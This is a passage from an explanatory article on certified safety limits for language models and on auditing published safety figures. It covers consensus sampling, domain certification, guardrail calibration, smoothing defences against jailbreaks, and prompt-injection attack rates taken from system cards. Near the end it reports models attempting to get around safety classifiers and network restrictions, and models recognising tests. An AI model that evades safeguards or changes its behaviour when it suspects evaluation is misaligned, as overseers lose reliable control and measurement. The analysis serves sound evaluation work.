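where ρ is the chance that the fallback output is unsafe. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows, but it is small only if R × Z is large. In the three-model example with R = 5, it raises the proved limit from 0.5% to as much as 5.5%. In the 500-token example, about 99.7% of requests would reach the fallback after 1,000 rounds, so the limit would say almost nothing. The paper reports better safety and usefulness than consensus sampling in its experiments, but those results are measurements and don't restore the proof.

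### Domain certification

A company that runs a chatbot for health questions may want a guarantee that nobody can use it for advice on tax fraud. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, get a limit that holds for every prompt by comparing a large general model L with a small guide model G, which the developer trains only on text about the intended subject. Their sampler, VALID, has four steps:

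1. Let L write a reply y of N tokens to the prompt x.
2. Compute L(y | x), the probability of that reply under L, and G(y), the probability that G would write it without seeing any prompt.
3. Accept y if L(y | x) is at most 2^(dN) × G(y), where the developer chooses d.
4. Otherwise try again, up to T times in total, and then abstain.

A round can return y only if y passes step 3. It then does so with probability L(y | x), which step 3 limits to 2^(dN) × G(y). Over T rounds,

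probability of returning y ≤ T × 2^(dN) × G(y).

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so rewording the prompt can't raise the limit. Suppose d = 5, T = 1 and the reply has 20 tokens. If the reply is off-topic and G gives its tokens an average probability of 2^-10, about one in a thousand, the limit is 2^-100, or about 10^-30. If the reply is on-topic and the average is 2^-4, the limit is above 1 and has no effect.

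This bound limits the probability of each individual off-topic reply. An operator would rather limit the chance of getting any off-topic reply, which is the sum over all of them, but Emde and colleagues call that sum intractable. For 20-token replies with d = 5, the formula limits the total to at most 2^100 times the probability that G writes something off-topic of that length. Guaranteeing a total below 1% would require that probability to be under about 10^-32, which is too small to establish by sampling from G.

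Emde and colleagues instead report the highest limit found on a test set of off-topic replies. In their medical experiment, L was Llama-3-8B, G had 184 million parameters, and the off-topic replies came from a general question-answering dataset. With one attempt per request, lowering the highest limit to 10^-5 meant rejecting 15% of good medical answers. They also tested the method on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions, counting an answer only if the model was right and the sampler would accept the matching full-length answer. The score fell from 73.4% without the restriction to 66.7% at a limit of 10^-5 and 47.7% at 10^-10.

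One paper suggests that a service with ten requests per second could limit the probability of each off-topic reply to about 10^-9 if it can tolerate one reply from a set of such replies per year. That arithmetic works for one particular reply, but if 10,000 different replies were all at the limit, the service would produce about 3,000 off-topic replies a year.

The proof works because the guide model G doesn't see the prompt, but this also causes mistakes. G gives "Once a year" the same score whether the question is how often to file a tax return or how often to shower, though it is a good answer only to the first. G may also fail to distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite. The certificate therefore restricts the subject of the replies but doesn't show that replies on that subject are safe, since a medical answer can recommend a dangerous dose.

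### A guardrail with a calibrated limit

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, use a guardrail, a model that scores text for safety, while the main model is still writing:

1. Let the model write until it reaches the end of a claim, usually at a full stop or a new line.
2. Have the guardrail score the text so far.
3. If the "safe" score doesn't exceed the highest unsafe score by a chosen margin, delete the claim and write a new one.
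4. If the model stays stuck for too long, add random changes to its stored internal state so that it writes something different.

The limit on risk comes from a separate calibration step. The developer fixes all the settings, runs the whole procedure on n calibration prompts, and averages the guardrail's risk scores, which range from 0 to 1. If the average is r and the permitted error rate is δ, an upper limit b on the true average solves

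r ln(r/b) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − b)) = ln(1/δ)/n.

The method also computes a limit from a second formula, based on the binomial distribution, and uses the lower of the two. With 500 prompts, an average score of 0.10 and δ = 5%, the limit is about 13%. If the average is zero, the first formula gives 1 − δ^(1/n), the same bound as a test of n outputs with no failures. The guarantee thus comes from a statistical test of a modified sampler, and it needs about as many samples as any other test.

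The paper's theorem is worded as if at least 1 − δ of individual outputs have a risk below the limit, but the proof covers only the average risk. Suppose δ is 5%, and 10% of outputs get a risk score of 1 while the rest get 0. The average is 0.10, which is below the limit of about 0.13, but 10% of outputs exceed the limit, twice the share that the theorem's wording would allow.

The calibration prompts also have to be exchangeable with future ones, which means that reordering the combined sequence of old and new prompts wouldn't change its probability. Prompts drawn independently from one unchanging population meet this condition. It fails when the calibration prompts come from a public benchmark and the future ones from next month's traffic, or when an attacker writes prompts after studying the calibrated guardrail. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of queries or attacks could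 undermine the guarantee.

The calibrated limit can understate harm when the same guardrail both filters the outputs and scores what remains. Suppose 10% of a model's drafts are harmful, and the guardrail detects nine in ten of those and gives all other drafts a score of 0. After filtering, about 1.1% of the outputs are harmful, but every output has a score of 0. The calibrated limit could then approach zero as the number of calibration outputs grows, while the harm rate stays at 1.1%. A tester who wants a limit on harm should have people, or at least a different judge, label the calibration outputs.

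Without the random changes in step 4, the procedure doesn't always give the model's own output distribution restricted to texts that pass the guardrail, although Kang and colleagues claim that it does. Suppose two opening claims are equally likely and both pass, but every continuation of the first passes and only 10% of continuations of the second do. The restricted distribution would start with the first claim 91% of the time. The procedure keeps whichever opening it drew and rewrites only the continuation, so it starts with the first claim 50% of the time. The calibrated limit doesn't depend on Kang and colleagues' claim, because calibration uses the outputs the procedure actually produces.

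In the experiments, two Llama models received harmful requests that included text optimised to defeat their safety training. All the certified settings kept the average guardrail risk below the target of 0.10. Picking the safest of ten complete replies took over 40 seconds per request. Claim-by-claim rewriting took about 7 seconds, or under 5 seconds when the guardrail stored its earlier calculations.

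### Random changes to the prompt

Another kind of certificate protects a harmful-prompt detector from an attacker who changes a few words. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that makes randomly altered copies of a prompt, for example by masking each token with probability β. A second model repairs each copy, and the detector labels the result. The prompt's score is the probability that the detector flags a repaired copy, and the system treats the prompt as harmful if the score is at least a threshold τ.

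Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens. With probability β^d, the masking hides all d of them, and the copy is then indistinguishable from a copy of the original prompt. The attack can therefore make a difference in at most 1 − β^d of cases:

score after the attack ≥ original score − (1 − β^d).

For β = 0.1 and an original score of 99.9%, the limit is 0.999 − 0.99 = 0.9% after two replacements and zero after three. The certificate therefore covers two tokens if τ is below 0.9%.

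Chen and colleagues certified 50 harmful requests using 1,000,000 random copies of each. For every request, they computed a 99% lower confidence bound on the original score and put it into the inequality. The 99% applies to each request separately, not to all 50 at once. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 processors.

With GPT-4o as the detector, the certificates covered an average of 2.00 replaced tokens with random masking and 2.02 with random replacement. For three smaller models, the averages were between 1.0 and 1.9. Even with a million copies, all flagged by the detector, masking at β = 0.1 can certify at most four tokens at the threshold that Chen and colleagues used. Attackers in their other experiments added 20 tokens, and these certificates cover only replacements, not insertions or deletions. In a separate test, where the attacker could change tokens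 only after a fixed opening, the averages were about 6.5.

The threshold was 0.000046, so the system has to treat a prompt as harmful if the detector flags one copy in about 22,000. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the results for a threshold of 0.1, the average certificate fell to zero tokens. With a threshold as low as 0.000046, a few mistakes by the detector are enough for a real service to block a harmless prompt, and the threshold was calibrated on a limited set of harmless prompts. The service would also need about 65,000 copies of a prompt to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag when the score is exactly at the threshold. With a single copy, it could miss such a prompt almost every time. A certificate for the detector doesn't cover what the language model would write if a prompt got through.

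### A proved formula with a fitted input

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence by Robey and colleagues, randomly changes characters in a prompt, sends N altered copies to the model and takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once the defence has changed at least k characters of the attacker's added text. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models and found that attack success declined gradually and didn't reach zero.

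They replace "always fails" with "fails with probability at least 1 − ε". If a is the chance that one altered copy defeats the attack, then

a ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k changes fall in the attacker's text).

The defence succeeds if at least half of the N copies defeat the attack, and the binomial distribution gives that probability.

In their case study, Kumarappan and Mehrotra aim for a 95% success rate against one type of attack on Llama 2. They fit the curve 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013 to the measured attack success rates and find that it falls below 5% at k = 6, so they set ε = 5%. The prompt has 240 characters, including 100 from the attacker, and the defence changes 24 of the 240. At least six of those changes fall in the attacker's text 97.8% of the time, so a is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 92.9%. They recommend ten copies, for which the formula gives a success rate above 99.99%.

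The inequality is proved, but the 5% is an estimate from a fitted curve, and the calculation ignores error in the fit. The curve also averages over many attacks, while the guarantee for the vote requires ε to hold for each one. Suppose 5% of attacks survive any random changes and the other 95% always fail after six changes. The average survival rate is still 5%, but extra copies don't help against the surviving attacks, so the defence succeeds about 95% of the time however many copies it uses. The 99.99% is therefore a projection from past attacks, and a new attack designed to survive random changes could follow a different curve.

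A tester could support a claimed value of ε for a particular attack by drawing fresh altered copies with at least k changes and computing a confidence bound. If the attack succeeds on none of 59 copies, the tester can say with 95% confidence that ε is below 5% for that attack. A claim about a population of attacks would also need a random sample of attacks from that population.

### What a deployer would get

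These certified numbers measure different things, so a deployer can't rank the methods by which number is smaller. A limit of 10^-5 on the probability of a single off-topic reply may be weaker in practice than a limit of 1% on the total probability of all harmful replies.

| Method | What the number limits | Main cost | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling | Risk on one prompt, at R times that of the safest s models | Abstention; up to R drafts, each scored by all k models | k, s and R; evidence for the safe models' risk; abstention rate; harm per answer |
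| Domain certification | Each single off-topic reply, for any prompt | Rejected good answers; training and running the guide model | d and T; the off-topic test set; rejection rate on good answers |
| C-SafeGen | Average guardrail score on prompts like the calibration set | Rewriting and repeated scoring | n and δ; source of the prompts; who labelled the outputs; number of settings tried |
| Random masking or replacement | Number of changed tokens that a detector withstands | Up to a million copies per prompt | β and τ; number of copies; whether confidence is per prompt or joint; false alarms |
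| Relaxed SmoothLLM | Success against attacks like those tested | N replies per request | The attacks and the fit; uncertainty in ε; variation between attacks |

Suppose a general chatbot gets a million requests a day and has a target of one harmful answer per million. Consensus sampling with R = 5 would need safe models with an average risk of one in five million. Confirming that by plain sampling would take about 15 million clean outputs from each safe model, and would only cover harm that a judge can recognise. A C-SafeGen limit of 10% would be far too high for ordinary traffic, though it might be useful for the small share of requests that are deliberate attacks. A certificate for two changed tokens wouldn't cover attacks that rewrite the whole prompt.

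A narrow service has better prospects. A medical chatbot could use domain certification to make particular off-topic replies extremely unlikely, and test its medical answers for harm separately. At the published 15% rejection rate, though, a service that generates a million good answers a day would withhold 150,000 of them. The deployer should measure that rate on its own users' questions, with a confidence interval, before deciding whether the limit justifies withholding those answers. A small test would leave too wide an interval. In the image experiment, three abstentions in 30 prompts were consistent with a true abstention rate from 2% to 27%.

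## Writing the report and auditing a published one

Readers can't know whether the filters were on, where the prompts came from or how often the judge was wrong unless the tester reports it. The form below has a row for each detail a reader needs in order to check a figure. The entries describe an invented test of Alder, an invented customer-service chatbot.

| Row | Entry for Alder |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | One-shot rate: the chance that the reply to one randomly drawn customer message gives practical help with a serious crime, as defined in the company's written policy |
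| Prompt source | 6,000 messages drawn at random from October 2026 traffic, one per customer, each with the conversation before it; customers who refused data use are missing |
| Sampling protocol | Alder 1.3 on the live serving software; temperature 1, no truncation; limit of 4,000 tokens, reached by 0.4% of replies; the product's system prompt; all filters on; one reply per message |
| Counts | 6,000 replies; the judge flagged 9; two people read those and confirmed 2 as harmful |
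| Judge error | The judge flagged 184 of 200 replies known to be harmful, so it catches at least 87.3% (97.5% confidence); the readers removed its false alarms |
| Bound and confidence | At most 0.138%, with 95% confidence, one-sided |
| Assumptions | Independent draws; future traffic like October's; the judge catches new harmful replies as often as the 200 known ones; correct readers; test size, judge and analysis fixed beforehand |
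| Claim | With 95% confidence, at most 0.14% of Alder 1.3's replies to customer messages like October's, with filters on, give practical help with a serious crime. |

The bound takes two steps, each with an error rate of 2.5%. With 2 events in 6,000, the exact upper limit on the rate of replies that are both harmful and flagged by the judge is 0.120%. Since the judge flags at least 87.3% of harmful replies, the harm rate is at most 0.120% / 0.873, or 0.138%. The best single estimate is 2 / (6,000 × 0.92), or about 0.036%. An operator planning moderation staff would want that estimate as well as the bound.

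Small changes to the claim can make it false or unsupported:

| Overclaim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "Alder is 99.97% safe." | This is the share of test replies without confirmed harm. The true harm rate could be four times the 0.03% observed. The test also covered only one kind of harm, so a reply that leaked a customer's address would have passed. |
| "With 95% confidence, an attacker has at most a 0.14% chance of getting criminal help from Alder." | October's customers didn't choose their messages to defeat the filters. If one message in 1,000 used a wording that always works, the rate would be 0.1%, within the bound, but an attacker who knew the wording would succeed every time. |
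| "Alder 1.3 is a third safer than version 1.2, whose limit was 0.21%." | Suppose the test of version 1.2 had 2,000 replies and no confirmed harm. With the same judge, its limit is 0.21%. The limit fell only because the new test was three times as large, and the old version had the cleaner record. |

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. To support such a claim, a tester needs to run both versions on the same prompts, with the same protocol and judge, and report an interval for the difference in scores.

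### What the official guidance covers

In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. In it, NIST asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. NIST also distinguishes variation from sampling a model's outputs from variation in which questions the test includes, which is the difference between the 0.06% and 2.95% bounds for one clean test. It suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as totals, and lists releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

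Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) calls for more attention to reliability, based on tests of 14 models in over 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. It points out that accuracy alone can't distinguish a model that always fails on the same tasks, like model B earlier, from one whose failures vary between runs, like model A. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, while the comment would make repeated runs a basic requirement. It also asks that reports include worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures. These are good suggestions for safety reports too, but five runs per task are too few to assess rare harm.

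In July 2026, national AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide for outside evaluators. They advise evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to record the sampling settings, the provider and whether safeguards were on. Evaluators should also run several trials per question, check an automatic judge against human labels on a representative sample, and report uncertainty. The institutes warn that the rule for combining attempts affects what a test measures, and they recommend keeping both the model's and the judge's logs.

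Some of this advice needs adapting for safety tests, because the guide is mostly about capabilities. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions to tune the prompts and settings and the rest for the final result. A safety tester who copies a live product's settings has little to tune, and using only 250 of 1,000 prompts for the final result would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.3% to 1.2%, assuming no failures in either case. The guide also mentions adjusting prompts to reduce refusals. That makes sense for finding out what a model can do, but it changes the prompt distribution, which is a problem if the claim is about ordinary use.

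*Evaluation Cards* (2026) criticizes existing reports for presenting scores without showing what they leave out. It proposes cards that separate the information needed to rerun a test from a fuller set that also includes the benchmark's goals, scoring rules, intended uses and known limits. A developer could publish every setting and random seed and still leave readers unable to tell what the score means. The cards show what information is missing but don't assign grades or pass marks.

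The institutes' guide explicitly excludes adversarial testing, even automated tests of refusals. It also excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it doesn't cover Alder's form. Nor does it cover how to interpret results. NIST's announcement doesn't explicitly exclude adversarial testing, but it limits the draft to automated benchmarks and leaves other types of evaluation to later guidelines. A fixed list of attacks might count as a benchmark, but attacks that adapt to the model's answers would not. *Evaluation Cards* covers how to report results, not which tests to run.

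NIST has since started work on another type that the institutes left out. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft on measuring uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to carry out a task. The draft is open for comment until February 22.

### Zero successes in 129 browser scenarios

To audit a published figure, a reader can copy what the developer disclosed into the form and ask about any rows still empty. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) includes a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page. Anthropic ran the model in 129 browser scenarios, and professional testers had ten attempts to attack it in each.

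| Row | What Anthropic published | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Target quantity | Share of scenarios with at least one success in ten attempts; share of all attempts that succeed | Which of the two matters for the decision? |
| Prompt source | 129 curated scenarios, not used in training, chosen so that the model always sees the attack | Which real tasks do they represent? |
| Sampling protocol | The Claude Cowork product's software, with "auto mode" or with no safeguards | How does the model do with the product's basic safeguards? |
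| Counts | Auto mode: 0 of 129. No safeguards: 11 of 129 with extended thinking, 15 of 129 without | Which scenarios failed, and how often? |
| Judge error | A program in each scenario checks for success | How often does it miss one? |
| Bound and confidence | None | See below |

If the 129 scenarios were independent random draws from some population, seeing no successes would give a 95% upper bound of 2.3% on the chance that ten attempts in a new scenario include at least one success. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately reduces the bound to 0.23%, but that bound applies to the average attempt in these scenarios, and only if repeated attempts are independent.

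Anthropic selected the scenarios, so the 2.3% upper bound applies only to a hypothetical population of similar scenarios. It still shows how little a sample of 129 can rule out. The failure rate could be lower in ordinary browsing, where most pages contain no attack, or higher against attackers with better methods. This configuration also provides only weak evidence of improvement over the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8. Auto mode failed in one of 129 scenarios for Opus 4.8 and in none for Opus 5, a difference that chance could easily explain.

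The sampling-protocol row has a more practical gap, because neither published figure applies to a customer who has auto mode turned off. Claude Cowork always uses probes, which look for injected instructions in what the model reads, and auto mode adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic did not include probes alone in the browser test. In a coding test with extended thinking, probes reduced the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 of 40 to 4 of 40, which suggests that they help but don't remove the risk.

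### From 3.1% to 20%

The same card has results from a prompt-injection benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they worked against several models. One attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every case were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.969^15, or 38%. Anthropic reports 20.0%. The Claude models show the same kind of gap:

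| Model | One attempt | 15 attempts, if all cases were equally vulnerable | 15 attempts, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The likely reason is that successes are concentrated in a few vulnerable cases, but the two published numbers for Sol aren't enough to determine how concentrated they are. The numbers fit a model in which about one attempt in seven succeeds on 22% of cases and no attempt succeeds on the rest. They also fit a model in which the success rate per attempt varies across cases according to a beta distribution with a of about 0.15 and b of about 4.6, so almost every case eventually fails. With 150 attempts per case, the first model predicts at least one success on 22% of cases, and the second predicts 41%. Under the first model, OpenAI could fix a limited list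 of cases, while under the second, new cases would keep failing as attackers persisted. Success counts for each scenario would help an auditor distinguish the models. The auditor should also ask whether each attempt used a new attack or repeated an old one.

Anthropic reports that Sol was ten times as likely as Opus 5 to be successfully attacked within 15 attempts. On a single attempt, Sol was about 15 times as likely. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include some. That difference would favour the other developers' models, so it can't explain Opus 5's lead. But the figures for Sol come from a competitor's report, so a buyer should ask OpenAI for its own results on the same attacks.

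Smaller differences are less reliable. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 2.6% against Claude Mythos 5. If all 28 scenarios count equally, each contributes up to 3.6 percentage points to the overall rate, so a modest change in one scenario's success rate could reverse the ranking.

### From 0% to 78.6%

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, has a computer-use test in which the model operates a graphical interface. The attacker is Shade, a program from the security company Gray Swan that refines its attacks over up to 200 attempts. These results include a separate coding test:

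| Test of Opus 4.6 | Thinking | Safeguards | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Extended or standard | On or off | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, original attacker | Extended | Off | 0% | 0% |
| Computer use, original attacker | Standard | Off | 0.29% | 7.14% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Extended | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Standard | Off | 20.0% | 85.7% |
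| Computer use, stronger attacker | Extended | On | 9.7% | 57.1% |
| Computer use, stronger attacker | Standard | On | 10.0% | 64.3% |

With extended thinking and no safeguards, the computer-use result rose from 0% to 78.6% when Anthropic switched to a stronger version of the attacker. Anthropic switched because the previous model had already reached 0% on the old test, so that test could not show further improvement.

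Customers who saw only a headline of 0% would have concluded that the model resists these attacks, although a better attacker succeeded in most of the scenarios. A headline of 78.6% would have left out the clean coding result, the effect of the safeguards and the much lower rate for a single attempt. It would also have needed Anthropic's caveat that real attacks would probably succeed less often, because the injections were always discoverable and the scenarios were simplified. Because Anthropic published all of these results, outsiders can see how much the success rate depends on the attacker.

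Converting the percentages to counts shows how small the computer-use test was. The 200-attempt results for computer use are all multiples of one fourteenth, and the July card describes a computer-use test with 14 cases. The 0% is therefore 0 of 14, and the 78.6% is 11 of 14. Even for the original attacker, no successes in 14 random draws would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 19%. For the stronger attacker, 11 of 14 gives a 95% interval of 49% to 95%.

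The same conversion helps with a browser test in the February card, which reports successful attacks in 0.26% of scenarios with the older safeguards and 0.77% with the newer ones. Out of 389 scenarios, those rates are one and three, too few to show that the newer safeguards are worse. Anthropic adopted them because they raise far fewer false alarms.

Comparing one card with another can be even more misleading. In February, Shade never succeeded against Opus 4.6 in the coding test. In July, with the same number of attempts, and again with extended thinking and no safeguards, it succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 scenarios. A stronger attacker is a likelier explanation than a much less robust model. Anthropic says it optimised the July attacker on the same scenarios against "a previous set of models" and then used it on the latest ones. If Opus 4.8 was in that set, the test also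 exaggerates Opus 5's improvement over it, because the attacker was optimised against Opus 4.8 but not against Opus 5.

### Rates from monitoring and from suspicious models

Some figures in system cards come from monitoring instead of tests. In its own use of Opus 5 and earlier versions of it, Anthropic detected attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. To interpret this figure, an auditor needs the number of monitored completions and the monitor's true-positive rate. With 100,000 completions, the figure would mean at most nine detected cases, and with 100 million, it could mean almost 10,000.

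Other statements are judgements with no measured rate behind them. In its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. An auditor can examine the reasons for such a change but has no target quantity to put in the form and no bound to calculate.

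Anthropic released its next models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), examines what the Mythos 5.2 card reports about the model's recognition of tests. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal state linked this recognition to something the model did, compared with 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

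An auditor can't correct a result using the 43% alone. Suppose 1% of all transcripts contain misbehaviour, and all of it occurs in the 57% without this link, giving a rate of 1.75% in that group. The other 43% may include the most tempting situations, where the model would have misbehaved far more often if it hadn't suspected a test. A developer can investigate this by suppressing the internal signs of suspicion and repeating the audit, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6. If misbehaviour increases, the report should give both rates and any other effects the suppression had on the model.
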